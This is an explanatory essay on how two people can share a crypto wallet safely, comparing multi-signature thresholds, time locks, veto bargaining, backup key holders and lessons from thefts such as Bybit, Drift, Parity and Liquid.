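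Outright theft can make both two-key wallets less safe than a single key. Eyal shows that this happens whenever the chance of theft is greater than the gap between the chances of loss and leakage. A second key is one more thing to steal, and one stolen key defeats either rule, since the owner can't pay without it at 2-of-2 and the thief can pay with it at 1-of-2. If each key in the example also has a 2% chance of theft, the chance of failure rises to 5% for one key, 5.95% for 1-of-2 and 7.85% for 2-of-2, but only to 0.61% for 2-of-3.

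Eyal compared all 18 rules for a three-key wallet and found 2-of-3 best when losses and leaks are about equally likely. It stays best with some theft as long as every kind of fault is rare. If losses are much more common than leaks, any one key should be enough, and if leaks are much more common, the wallet should require all three. When theft is the only danger, the best four-key wallet is no safer than the best three-key one. When theft has a 1% or 2% chance and the other faults are rarer still, the best four-key rule accepts either one particular key together with any other, or the remaining three together.

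Nobody knows what percentages to put into these formulas. Eyal writes that studies of how often real users lose or leak keys are "critically missing". He also assumes that keys fail independently, which excludes events such as a house fire that destroys both phones.

### Thresholds that fall over time

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for a formula for the best threshold. They write the threshold as a fraction τ = m/n, so 2-of-3 is 0.67. Let p be the chance that the user can reach it and q the chance that an attacker can. Both fall as the threshold rises:

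p = 1 − (a/2)τ²

q = 1 − (b/2)τ²

A large a means that a higher threshold quickly shuts out the user, and a large b means the same for the attacker. If the account contains V, the user loses V when they can't reach the threshold, and on average half of V when both can. The expected loss is therefore

V(1 − p) + (V/2)pq

and it is smallest at

τ* = √((b − a) / (ab))

With a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is 0.77, or roughly 3-of-4. With b = 1.5, it falls to 0.58, close to 3-of-5. Buying a safe for the keys raises b, so someone who does this should require a larger share of signatures, though many people would expect the opposite.

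The formula does not estimate real probabilities well. Ray and Saraswathi chose the curves because they are easy to solve. With a = 1, the formula implies that a user with a 2-of-3 wallet would be locked out 22% of the time. It also gives the same result for 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, because both require 0.67 of the keys. But with the 2% and 1% keys from the earlier example, moving from 2-of-3 to 4-of-6 cuts the chance of failure from 0.15% to about 0.015%.

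More usefully, they suggest that the threshold should change over time through a time lock, a condition in the wallet that takes effect only after a set date or delay. In their example, a company's chief executive, finance chief and operations chief share a 2-of-3 wallet. If the funds haven't moved for a year, any one of them can pay alone. After five years, the chairman can too, in case all three died in a plane crash.

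Ray and Saraswathi find that lowering the threshold over time is worthwhile if an attacker's chances shrink. If the attacker's chances grow faster than the user's shrink, perhaps because frequent use exposes the keys, the threshold should rise instead. They also conclude that users' gradual loss of keys doesn't by itself justify a lower threshold.

That last conclusion depends on their assumption that each passing year cuts the user's chance of access by the same proportion at every threshold, which means lowering the threshold can't slow the decline. Eyal's method, which counts individual keys, leads to a different conclusion. Suppose the chance of having lost each key grows from 2% to 20% over ten years, while the chance of a leak stays at 1%. A 2-of-3 wallet's chance of failure would rise from 0.15% to 10.4%, while a 1-of-3 wallet's would rise only from 2.97% to 3.8%. For a couple likely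 to lose track of old phones, that is a good reason to let the threshold fall over time.

### If Ben dies

*BIP 65* (Todd, 2014) proposed the Bitcoin instruction that makes such time locks possible. One of its examples closely resembles Ana and Ben's situation. Alice and Bob run a business and keep its money in a 2-of-2 wallet, but want to be able to recover the money if one of them is "hit by a bus". They appoint their lawyer, Lenny, as a backup. Alice and Bob can spend the money together at any time, and after three months Lenny can spend it with either of them.

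Todd says Alice and Bob don't give Lenny the third key in a 2-of-3 wallet because he could then join with either of them at any moment to steal the money. Lenny may also prefer a key that doesn't work yet, because criminals would have less reason to force it out of him.

A simpler version has no lawyer. The wallet needs both signatures until a certain date, and after that either holder can pay alone. If Ben dies in March and the date is 1 June, Ana waits until June and then pays the rent. She then controls the money, though Ben's heirs may still have a legal claim to part of it.

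Ben could lose everything under this version while he is alive. The wallet can check whether the date has passed, but not whether he has died, so on 1 June the time lock changes the mandate from both-to-sign to either-to-sign. Both holders know the date in advance. If they quarrel in March, Ana can refuse to sign anything until June and then send all 12,000 to herself. Ben can try the same thing, so the money goes to whoever submits a transaction first.

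The couple can keep moving the date back, but every extension needs both signatures, and either partner can withhold one. Bitcoin also has a relative time lock, which runs for a set period after the money arrives at its current address. As bips.dev's *BIP 112* explains, this avoids a fixed deadline that users can extend only with another transaction on the blockchain. If the couple regularly moved the money, each move would restart the clock automatically. But a holder who wanted the lock to open could still stop signing.

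A smart account could give Ben more protection by letting him object. Ana would request sole access, the account would wait 90 days, and Ben could cancel the request with his own key during that time. This protects him only if he is alive, has his key and notices the request. If he is in a coma or has lost his phone, Ana still gets the money. If he is well but stubborn, he can cancel every request, so this kind of time lock gives Ana access after Ben dies but doesn't resolve a disagreement between them.

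For USDC in a Safe, the couple would need a module with these rules, and both would have to approve it while both could still sign. If any payment restarts the clock, an AI agent that buys data every day from its own budget will keep restarting it long after Ben has died, so the clock should restart only when a holder signs.

The agent's budget can also let one holder recover the fund alone. If Ben dies while the agent still has an allowance of 50 USDC a day with no end date, Ana can tell it to pay her until she has the whole fund. But Ben could also take the fund this way during a quarrel, so they shouldn't set up a budget for this purpose unless both accept that risk.

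### When the other holder is the opponent

These models all assume one owner and an outside attacker. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) extends the method to wallets with many keys and passwords but keeps the same assumption. In a shared account, however, one of the owners may try to take the money or block a payment.

Once Ana and Ben fall out, Ben's key is "stolen" from Ana's point of view, in Eyal's sense of the word, because Ben can use it and she can't. By Eyal's definition, a 2-of-2 wallet has then failed her because she can't pay without Ben's approval, and a 1-of-2 wallet has failed her because Ben can spend the funds alone. Storing the keys more carefully doesn't help. With a 2-of-3 wallet, the outcome depends on who holds the third key and what that person decides.

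Eyal counts both kinds of failure equally, but Ana probably wouldn't. If Ben has taken the money, she has to try to get it back from him. If he is refusing to sign, the 12,000 is still in the account, he can't spend it either, and he may change his mind next week. That makes a refusal less serious than a lost key, unless the rent is due before he agrees to sign.

Ana may not be able to tell whether Ben has lost his key or is refusing to sign, since he can refuse and say that he lost his phone. The blockchain looks the same either way, and no test can prove that he no longer has a copy of the key.

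### The price of a veto

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They were thinking mainly of governments, but their reasoning applies to any group that spends shared money. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib's online edition) divides the cost of a decision rule into two parts. External costs are the harm that members can suffer from decisions they didn't agree to. These fall as more people must consent, and reach zero when everyone must. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people required. The best rule has the lowest total of the two.

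An either-to-sign mandate is what Buchanan and Tullock call the "any person" rule. They illustrate it with a town where any resident can order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense. The town ends up with too many repairs because whoever orders one gets most of the benefit and pays a small part of the cost. The effect is weaker with two holders. If Ben spends 100 USDC from the shared fund on headphones, half of the money is Ana's, so he gains whenever the headphones are worth more than 50 USDC to him.

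Under a both-to-sign mandate, Ana can refuse to pay for the headphones. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that a rational person would always want such a rule if reaching agreement took no time or effort. Anyone who stood to lose from a decision could ask for compensation before consenting. Ana might agree to the 6,000 for Ben's brother if Ben counted it as his half of the fund. If no terms were acceptable to both, that suggests Ana would lose more from the payment than Ben would gain.

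Requiring agreement does have a drawback, however, because each holder controls a signature the other needs. Suppose the landlord offers Ana and Ben a 600 USDC discount for paying a year's rent in advance. An even split would give them 300 each, but Ben says he will sign only if he gets 500. Ana would still gain 100 from the deal, so she has a reason to give in, and Ben has a reason to seem unwilling to compromise. Buchanan and Tullock observe that this kind of bargaining rewards the more stubborn and apparently more unreasonable person. Ben would also lose by refusing, since he gets no share of the discount without a deal.

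Buchanan and Tullock expect two rational people to reach an agreement eventually, because the gain is still available after each failed attempt. But a discount that ends on Friday can expire before they agree, and a landlord may evict a couple who are still arguing about paying the rent.

Ben could also link two payments and refuse to sign for the rent until Ana signs for the 6,000. Who gives way then depends on who would suffer more from waiting. If Ben can stay with his brother and Ana has nowhere else to go, his threat is stronger. In an abusive relationship, a controlling partner could use a both-to-sign mandate to keep the other from the money they need to leave, without stealing anything. Someone in Ana's position needs some money she can spend alone.

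In larger groups, a rule that falls just short of unanimity greatly weakens anyone who holds out. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a planning rule that requires a landowner to get the consent of 80% of the neighbours. A neighbour who demands too much risks getting nothing, because the landowner can turn to others. Similarly, five flatmates with a 4-of-5 wallet can still approve payments if one of them doesn't sign. Ana and Ben, as the only two holders, can only choose between requiring both signatures and requiring one, unless they bring in someone else.

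The couple can still make a veto less valuable by keeping less money in the joint account. Buchanan and Tullock recommend breaking a large decision into small ones, so that there is less to gain from holding out on each. If the couple keep 1,000 USDC in the account and top it up every month, a refusal ties up 1,000 instead of 12,000. They can also require more signatures for some decisions than for others. Buchanan and Tullock would require close to unanimous consent for decisions that could take away someone's property, and accept less for routine ones. For this couple, that supports two signatures for a large gift or a change of signers, and one for the electricity bill.

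Buchanan and Tullock's theory implies that people with sharp differences will be afraid of any rule except unanimity, but the bargaining it requires will take them too much time and effort. People who know each other well and want similar things can agree unanimously with little effort, though they hardly need the rule. Buchanan and Tullock advise communities with sharp differences to do less together. For Ana and Ben, that would mean dividing most of the money while they can still agree on how.

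### A relative, a lawyer, a company or a judge

A third key gives Ana someone else to ask when Ben can't or won't sign. It helps with lost keys even if its holder isn't very reliable. Suppose the couple give it to Ana's aunt, who has a 10% chance of losing it, and all the other chances stay the same. The wallet would fail 0.46% of the time, compared with 3.97% at 2-of-2. Mouallem and Eyal reach a similar conclusion for more complicated wallets, in which a few easily forgotten passwords can cut the risk of failure by "orders of magnitude".

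But the aunt can also help one holder against the other. The third key lowers the couple's risk by about 3.5 percentage points, so they are worse off with it if there is more than about a 3.5% chance that one of them will want to take the money and the aunt will go along with it. She is Ana's aunt, so Ben may put that chance higher than Ana does. Ben's brother would be an even worse choice when the couple are arguing about a gift to him.

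A lawyer is more likely to be neutral and can ask for a death certificate before signing. The couple can write down when the lawyer should sign, for example only if one holder has died, can't make decisions or has confirmed a lost key in person. But the fees may be hard to justify for 12,000 USDC.

Companies also sell this service. Ray and Saraswathi name Unchained, Casa and OnRamp as firms with 2-of-3 products for Bitcoin. Bitkey is another such product. The customer has one key in a phone app and one in a separate device, and the company Block has the third. Block can't move the money alone, but a customer with both the phone and the device can move it without Block. Two holders could each take one of the customer's keys. They would then need to know exactly when the company will sign with only one of them, because a company that helps anyone who has lost a device could also help Ben if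 he says that Ana's phone is gone. A company may be better than an aunt at looking after a key, but it doesn't know the couple and has to rely on documents.

If the company closes, Ana and Ben can still pay together, but they should replace its key while both can sign. Andresen recommended keeping a copy of the company's key, which suits a single owner but would give one holder two keys in a shared wallet. An AI agent could also hold the third key, but this would raise the neutrality problems described earlier.

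A court can order Ben to sign and penalise him if he doesn't, but it can't sign for him. If he has really lost his key, the order won't get the payment made. A bank, by contrast, can carry out a court's order without its customer's help. If a lawyer or company holds a third key, a judge can order them to sign with Ana, and the payment goes through whatever Ben does.

| Arrangement | Ben has died or lost his key | Ben refuses to sign | Ben wants to take the money |
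|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2, no spare key | Nobody can pay | Nobody can pay | Ana can stop him |
| 2-of-2, then either holder alone after a year | Ana can pay after a year | Ana can pay after a year | Ben can take it after a year |
| 2-of-3 with an outsider | Ana pays with the outsider | The outsider decides | The outsider decides |
| 2-of-2, with an outsider's key that works after three months | Ana pays with the outsider after three months | The outsider decides after three months | The outsider decides after three months |
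| 2-of-2 and a court order | Nobody can pay | A judge can put pressure on Ben | Ana can stop him |

Todd's arrangement, in which the outsider's key works only after a delay, seems the best fit for a couple who want to require both signatures. Until the delay ends, neither can spend without the other, even with the outsider's help, which gives the other holder time to object or go to court. The couple have to keep renewing the delay, because once it runs out they have an ordinary 2-of-3 wallet. They also need enough money elsewhere to live on for three months.

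### Parity, where every key still worked

In November 2017, hundreds of groups using Parity Technologies' multi-signature wallets on Ethereum lost access to their money, although they had lost no keys and nobody was refusing to sign. To save on fees, each wallet stored only a little code and relied on a single shared program, called a library, for everything else, including making payments.

Thieves had exploited a fault in an earlier version on 19 July, and Parity put a corrected library in place the next day. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Parity Hack May Impact ETH 500,000 or $146 Million* reproduces the company's alert about a fault in the new library. The library could be turned into a wallet, and whoever did that first became its owner. On 6 November, a user known as devops199 called the function that did this, then used the owner's power to delete the library. Every wallet that depended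 on it could still receive money but could not send it.

According to Finance Magnates' *Parity*, the user wrote "I accidentally killed it" and gained nothing from the deletion. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* gives Parity's count as 587 wallets and 513,774.16 ether, then worth about $162 million. The law firm Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* reports that someone had pointed out the weakness on the code-sharing site GitHub in early August and recommended that Parity call the function itself, so that nobody else could become the owner. Parity had not done this by November.

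The owners' signatures were useless because the code that would have checked them was gone. Patrick McCorry, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2017), said that only a hard fork could bring it back, meaning a change to Ethereum's rules that its operators would have to adopt. In December, Parity proposed four versions of such a change, all of which would let the creator of a deleted program put new code at its old address. Hacking Distributed (2017) pointed out that the new code could differ from the old, and that the creator of any program able to delete itself would gain this power. People who had checked such a program before trusting it could later find a different one in its place. Ethereum's users never agreed on a rescue, and the money stayed frozen.

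Eyal's four states don't cover this case, since every key was safe. Neither a threshold of 1 nor an aunt with a spare key would have helped. Accounts made with Safe also share one copy of their code. They don't necessarily have Parity's fault, and since 2024 Ethereum has no longer let an established program delete itself in this way. But any add-on the couple install for a time lock or a recovery key adds code that could go wrong, and far fewer people will have checked one written specially for them than checked Parity's library. They can limit the damage by choosing a widely used add-on, trying it with a small sum first, and keeping a few months' rent somewhere that doesn't depend on it.

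## Stolen, deceived and inattentive signers

Parity's users couldn't pay although their keys still worked. An account can also work exactly as designed and pay a thief, because it counts valid signatures but can't check why each signer gave one. Someone may have stolen Ana's key, a false display may have misled her, or she may have approved without reading. In each case her signature is valid, although she hasn't judged the payment.

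### Faults that signers share

Suppose that each signer has a 5% chance of failing when a wrong payment comes up, either by approving it or by having lost control of their key. Suppose too that one signer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. A 2-of-2 wallet then makes the wrong payment only if both fail, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. In a 2-of-3 wallet, any two failures are enough:

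3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%

The first part covers the three ways exactly two signers can fail, and the second covers all three failing. The same method gives 0.12% for a 3-of-5 wallet.

Now add a 1% chance of a fault that affects everyone at once, such as wallet software that shows all the signers a false recipient. The wrong payment then goes through however many signatures the account requires, so

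total = 1% + 99% × the independent figure

| Rule | Independent failures only | With a 1% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5.00% | 5.95% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |

If failures are independent, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 prevents 84% of the wrong payments that would have gone through. With the shared fault, it prevents only 35%, and adding more signers cannot bring the total below 1%. Ana and Ben would do better to keep a 2-of-3 wallet and reduce the shared fault, because cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total to 0.82%.

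These percentages are invented, but the large thefts of the past few years show that shared faults are common enough to plan for.

### Several keys, one thief

Ronin Network, a blockchain for the game Axie Infinity, lost 625 million dollars in March 2022. *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners* (Lamby, Zieglmeier and Ziegler, 2023) describes how attackers obtained a privileged user's private keys and withdrew money that only such users could release. They also misused the signature of a validator (a computer that helps approve transactions) belonging to the group Axie DAO.

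Lamby and colleagues conclude that multi-signature wallets reduce the risk of depending on one key holder but don't remove it, because thieves have stolen several holders' keys before. They also point out that software can find every function in a contract that needs a privileged key, but can't determine how people look after those keys. The blockchain shows that Ana and Ben's account lists two addresses, but it doesn't show whether both keys are on the same laptop, in which case a thief would need to break into only one machine.

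The thieves in two large attacks on exchanges in autumn 2026 apparently didn't need to steal keys. Exchanges use automated systems that sign customers' withdrawals once a request passes certain checks. On 24 September, attackers forged transfer approvals, and Bitget's system accepted them. Bitget said its private keys remained safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *North Korea named as primary suspect in $387 million Bitget crypto hack* (2026).

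Binance lost far more on 29 October, about 6.34 billion dollars. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports Binance's preliminary findings that attackers took over engineers' computers, partly through one of its internal AI tools, and then got into its signing service. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026), the analytics firm TRM Labs separately inferred from the transfers that the signing system itself had signed for the attackers. Phishing could have explained the Ethereum theft on its own, but the attackers also emptied wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary signed transfers. Binance's investigation is still under way.

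These two attacks are weak evidence about how well people check payments, because machines did the signing. They are more relevant to a couple who leave their key shares with a company. If the company's server signs any request that arrives with the right login, a thief who can send such requests doesn't need the shares, as the Bankr loss of 4 May also showed.

### Signers who approve something else

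On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about 1.4 billion dollars from the exchange Bybit when its treasury team used Safe's multi-signature software to sign what they intended as a transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. The security firm Sygnia traced the theft to code that attackers had placed in a storage area for Safe's web application (AMBCrypto, 2025). The code targeted Bybit and changed the details of a transaction while people were signing it. Safe stated that its contracts were unaffected.

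The contract accepted the transaction because it had enough valid signatures from listed signers. Bybit kept the keys for this wallet offline, which protects them from theft but doesn't prevent signers from using them on the wrong transaction. The altered web application was a shared fault of the kind in the table, and another signer who relied on it would have been exposed to the same deception.

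The security company Blockaid calls this blind signing, because signers approve data they can't read for themselves. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Exchange Hack Analysis* (2025) relays Blockaid's view that the attack mirrored earlier ones on the exchange WazirX and the lending service Radiant Capital, both in 2024. Digital Money Box's *$285M Bug Or Human Error* (2026) puts WazirX's loss at $235 million, and Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* (2026) puts Radiant's at $50 million.

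In April 2026, an attacker stole from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. Any two members of a five-person council could change Drift's most powerful settings with immediate effect. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to induce two members to sign harmful transactions in advance. The attacker never stole the members' keys, but used the signed transactions to become Drift's administrator, weaken its safeguards and withdraw about 285.3 million dollars in some 12 minutes.

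Nexus Mutual describes six months of preparation, during which people with false identities met Drift's contributors in several countries. The signatures used in the theft were only a few days old, although Nexus Mutual dates the advance signing to months before it. BlockSec traces the first signs of collected approvals to 23 March. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, which made those approvals useless, and the attacker had apparently obtained new ones by 30 March. BlockSec was writing two days after the theft, before Drift had published a full account, so exactly what the two members saw on their screens remained unclear.

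### Approvals that don't expire

A Solana transaction normally expires soon after signing if nobody submits it. The attacker used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until someone changes a stored number. Durable nonces let people sign offline or submit later. Here, the feature also let the attacker collect approvals separately and choose when to use them.

Some arithmetic shows how much this helps a thief. Suppose a thief sends ten misleading requests to each of five council members, and each request has a 5% chance of success. The chance that a given member signs at least one of them is

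1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If approvals never expire, the thief can collect them one by one, and there is a 67% chance that at least two of the five members will have signed after ten rounds. If approvals expire before the next request, two members have to sign in the same round, which has a 2.3% chance of happening in any one round and about a 20% chance over ten. Raising the threshold to three would lower the chance in any one round to 0.12%.

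Drafts in Ana and Ben's Safe don't expire either, so a signature that someone tricks Ana into giving on Monday may still work in June. The draft becomes unusable if a different payment with the same number goes through first, but a thief can give the draft number 50 and wait until the account reaches it. Ana should check the number too, and if a payment supposedly due today isn't next in line, ask why.

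### Eleven signatures and one bug

A high threshold didn't protect Liquid, a network that exchanges use for fast Bitcoin transfers. Liquid locks bitcoin in a shared wallet and issues one token for each coin. Paying the bitcoin out requires signatures from 11 of 15 computers, called functionaries. On 6 September 2026, 11 functionaries signed a payment of about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* explains that the tokens exchanged for this bitcoin should never have existed.

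Crypto Valley Journal's *Liquid Network-Hack* (2026) reports that, according to preliminary analyses, a software bug let the attackers create tokens with no bitcoin behind them. Nobody had stolen a functionary's key. Before paying, the functionaries checked that the recipient's address was authorised but not that the tokens were backed. They signed about twenty minutes after the request came in.

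Repeating an incomplete check eleven times doesn't catch what the check leaves out. Different software might have helped. An independent service, mempool.space, rejected the batch of transactions that contained the payout request, while the public viewer run by Blockstream, the network's main developer, accepted it. A developer had written a fix for the suspected bug on 3 August, but the version Liquid was running didn't include it.

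*Hackers steal $320M in bitcoin from Liquid Network, return most of it* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the attackers presented themselves as well-meaning hackers and returned most of the bitcoin after Liquid fixed the fault.

### What a signature covers

Ana and Ben can also approve less than they think, even when the screen is correct and they read it carefully. A signature protects only the fields that were signed, and an agreement about a purchase usually includes more than those. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the authority gap.

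When an agent shops for someone, its software may record the seller, the order, the price, a deadline and which company is supposed to submit the payment. In the usual x402 payment, the wallet signs six fields: the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest time for the payment, and a one-time number. The signature is also tied to one token on one network. But the signed data doesn't include the order or restrict who may submit the payment.

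You and colleagues tested 12 ways of authorising a payment. They generated 300 purchases for each and attempted nine kinds of violation, such as paying somebody else, taking too much, paying after the deadline or repeating the payment. They ran the attacks on local copies of contract code that real payments use, plus a few designs of their own. Two of the 108 combinations didn't need a run, which left

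106 × 300 = 31,800 trials

All of the results matched the predictions made from the contracts' rules. Against the usual x402 payment, seven of the nine attacks failed every time. The other two always succeeded, because anyone who had the signature could submit it, and a seller who checked only the recipient and the amount would accept it for a different order at the same price. Unlimited standing approval, an older method, was vulnerable to six of the nine attacks.

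They then examined 26,653 USDC authorisations from Base, sampled between 4 May and 16 November 2026. In 98.7% of them, the payment took a route that any holder of the signature could have used. The median sum was about half a cent. In a smaller sample of 2,674, 40.1% overlapped in time with another authorisation for the same payer, recipient and amount, so a seller who checked nothing else couldn't have told the two apart.

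Someone who intercepts one of these signatures can't send the money to themselves, so the 98.7% figure is less alarming than it sounds. They can submit the signature before the intended company does, hold it back for a while, or try to get two services for one payment. You et al. didn't look for cases in which anyone had done so, and sellers can avoid the confusion between orders by keeping track of the one-time numbers. The researchers also wrote the predictions, the attacks and the scoring themselves, although they tried to limit the risk of bias by judging success only from balances and transaction logs.

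The experiments cover accounts with a single key, so they don't show what happens in a Safe. But a Safe draft has no field for the purpose of a payment either. Suppose Ana agrees to pay a workshop 180 USDC for repairing her bicycle, and Ben has left his there for a repair at the same price. Both sign the draft, and their signatures fix the workshop's address and the amount, but Ben can still tell the workshop that the payment was for his bicycle. The second signature doesn't prevent this, because it covers the same fields as the first.

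One solution is to compute the one-time number from the terms of the purchase. If somebody changes the order, the number no longer matches, so the seller can detect the change. Controlling who submits the payment is harder and often requires an extra contract between buyer and seller. You et al. built one called Mandatelock, which rejected all 10,800 payments whose terms they had altered. It uses 25% more gas than a transfer that only the recipient can submit, or about 0.02 cents at the prices they used.

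The extra contract also makes the payment harder for a person to read. The wallet shows the address that first receives the money, which is now the contract's. When You and colleagues tried this in one version of MetaMask, the approval screen named neither the seller nor the order. They suggest that wallets check the purchase terms against the one-time number and display the real seller. Until the couple's wallet does this, the more exact signature would make it harder for Ana to see whom she is paying.

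### Does the second signer read the draft?

We can't tell from the thefts how often a second signer catches a mistake, because refused payments rarely make the news. But we can work out how much the couple must read for the second signature to be worth having.

Suppose a holder who reads a draft misses a wrong payment 5% of the time, and a holder who doesn't read it approves anything. If Ana and Ben both read every draft, they let through 0.25% of wrong payments. If Ben reads all of them and Ana only every second one, her chance of missing a wrong payment rises to 52.5%, and the couple let through 2.6%. If each of them reads a share r of the drafts, without coordinating, the figure is

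(1 − 0.95r)²

When Ana and Ben each read 20% of the drafts, 66% of wrong payments go through. A single careful owner would let through 5%. To do better than that owner, they must each read at least 82%.

They also have a reason to read less than this. If Ben reads nothing, Ana's reading stops 95 of every 100 wrong payments. If Ben reads everything, he stops 95 and Ana stops fewer than five more. Ana therefore gains less from checking the more she trusts Ben to check. Ben can reason the same way about her, and then neither of them reads the draft. Seeing the other's signature already on the draft makes it easier to skip reading, since the signature looks like evidence that somebody has checked the payment.

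That argument applies only to payments that neither of them wants, such as one to a fraudster. Ben won't object to his own gift of 6,000 to his brother, so Ana is the only check on it, and her review matters as much as if she were the only signer. A both-to-sign mandate provides two checks against outsiders and honest mistakes but only one against a partner, and that one is lost if Ana gets used to approving whatever Ben has signed.

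People can reasonably be expected to read large payments more closely than small ones. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is wrong. A 20-second check then saves the couple about 0.005 cents on average for a purchase of 5.5 cents, and more than a dollar for a rent payment of 1,200 USDC. Anyone asked to approve 200 small purchases a day will sensibly stop reading them. But the rent arrives on the same screen with the same button, and Ana may press it out of habit, the reflex that Marino and Juels warned about.

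Approving very few payments has a drawback too, because the couple would get no practice in spotting wrong ones. At six payments a month, with one in 1,000 wrong, they would see a wrong one about every 14 years. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends regular training and war games for companies. More simply, Ben could occasionally propose a small payment to the wrong one of the couple's own addresses and see whether Ana notices. If she doesn't, they lose only the fee.

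Two careful signers can still miss an error if both check the draft only against the agent's explanation of it. At least one of them needs to look at the invoice itself and, if the landlord's address has changed, call the landlord on a number the signer already has.

### Separate devices and a second way of reading

The first remedy is to keep the signers' equipment separate. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), Trail of Bits judged that the signers had probably used general-purpose computers, and recommended machines reserved for signing, with limited connections. Dedicated machines are excessive for most households, but Ana and Ben can get part of the benefit by each signing on their own phone, or on a small device that stores a key and shows the payment on its own screen.

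Separate phones don't protect Ana and Ben against a fault in an app they both use. If their wallet software comes from different companies, the 1% fault may no longer affect both at once. Each holder's own chance of failure is then 5.95%, and a 2-of-2 account makes a wrong payment 0.35% of the time instead of 1.25%. The improvement will be smaller if both apps get the draft's description from the same queue service.

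The couple can also have a second program decode the draft. The signing device shows the transaction hash. Ana takes the recipient and sum from the invoice, adds the other fields, and has an independent program compute the hash. If it differs from the one on her device, theதransaction she is about to sign is not the one she intended. This check would catch a false display like the one at Bybit, as long as the device showed the correct hash and she hadn't copied the fields from the corrupted page. But it takes several minutes and some knowledge, and few people will do it for an electricity bill. It makes sense for a large payment or a change of signers.

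Companies also need to protect the people involved in a payment. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises treating high-risk approvals, access to systems and hiring as core security measures. In a household, that mostly means being suspicious when a new acquaintance, a job interviewer or a support agent asks one holder to install or sign something. That person can ask the other holder before agreeing.

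### Delays and fewer decisions

A delay between approval and payment gives people a second chance to notice a mistake. Drift had no delay, and BlockSec argues that one would have given the council time to block the change of administrator. The couple's 2-of-2 Safe would need an add-on that lets either of them cancel a payment alone during the delay, and they would need to be notified on a channel that the agent doesn't control. A day's delay on payments above 500 USDC would rarely cause trouble if the agent prepared the rent early enough.

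The delay also has to cover every route by which money can leave. Liquid's emergency procedure required a wait of about 56 days, but the attackers used the ordinary procedure. A suspected theft of 6.45 million dollars from a Safe on 16 November 2026 was similar. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) reports an analyst's finding that the attacker bypassed the multi-signature contract through a module that allowed certain addresses to pay on a single signature. Either someone had obtained the key to one of those addresses or the permissions were too broad. If Ana and Ben delay large payments but leave the agent an old allowance of 5,000 USDC, a thief can avoid the delay by using the allowance.

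Stopping a payment beforehand is much more useful than noticing it afterwards. Help Net Security reports that partners including Circle and Tether helped freeze almost 3 billion dollars within a day of the Binance theft. But the Bitget thieves exchanged their dollar tokens within minutes for a currency that nobody can freeze. A couple who have lost 6,000 USDC also can't expect an issuer to act as fast for them as it did for a victim as large as Binance.

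Holders have more time to check each payment if they approve fewer, larger ones. The couple can give the agent a small budget and keep joint approval for the six larger payments each month. Two minutes per payment, instead of 20 seconds, is enough for a holder to compare the address with an earlier payment and open the invoice. If both holders do this, they spend a combined 24 minutes a month.

But one large decision can do more damage than many small ones. If the agent combines several payments in one draft, it should include only recipients that Ana and Ben have already paid. The council members at Drift signed a change of administrator rather than a payment, and that change led to payments of 285 million dollars. Drafts that change the signers, the threshold, a module or a spending limit likewise need the most time from Ana and Ben, even though the sum shown on the screen is zero.

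## How shared crypto treasuries work in practice

Groups that run large shared funds routinely approve payments and signer changes, and much of this activity is public. Many use Safe. Akpan (2026), in *Safe posts record Q2 transaction activity as Safenet Beta reaches 54.8M SAFE*, reports that Safe accounts held $27.24 billion at the end of June, including $6.48 billion in stablecoins (tokens such as USDC that track an ordinary currency). Of the 63.4 million accounts, 2.73 million were active that month.

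The Safe Ecosystem Foundation's *Safe Q1 2026 Quarterly Report* gives a total of 35.25 billion dollars for the end of March, so the total fell by 23% in three months. A sharp drop in crypto prices in June probably explains part of the fall. On 3 February, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2026) had put the figure at over 60 billion. A drop of more than 40% in eight weeks would be surprising, so the February figure may include something the later ones leave out.

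The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many groups share money. According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation's *Quarterly Report Second Quarter 2026* (2026), World App, which has tens of millions of users, builds their wallets on Safe. Personal wallets like these don't need a second holder. By contrast, after an attack on Kelp DAO, a coalition coordinated about 300 million dollars through a single Safe, and more than 142,000 wallets took part. Nearly all of those contributors must have relied on a few signers, unlike Ana and Ben, who both own the money and both sign.

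Counting wallets was already difficult in 2020. In *Wallet Contracts on Ethereum*, di Angelo and Salzer (2021) studied the 36.7 million programs deployed on Ethereum by 22 December 2020, of which 170,000 were distinct after removing details such as built-in addresses. They analysed 40 wallet designs by hand, searched for other programs with the same characteristic functions, and found about 7.3 million wallets. Multi-signature wallets were one of six types. Because many wallets had never moved any money, they consider use over time more informative than the number created.

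### Thresholds and delays

Safe's second-quarter report has no figures on how many signers accounts have, what thresholds they use or how long draft transactions wait for signatures. A researcher could collect the first two from the blockchain, but delays are harder to measure because drafts usually wait in an off-chain queue. Individual cases show what some groups chose, which may not be typical.

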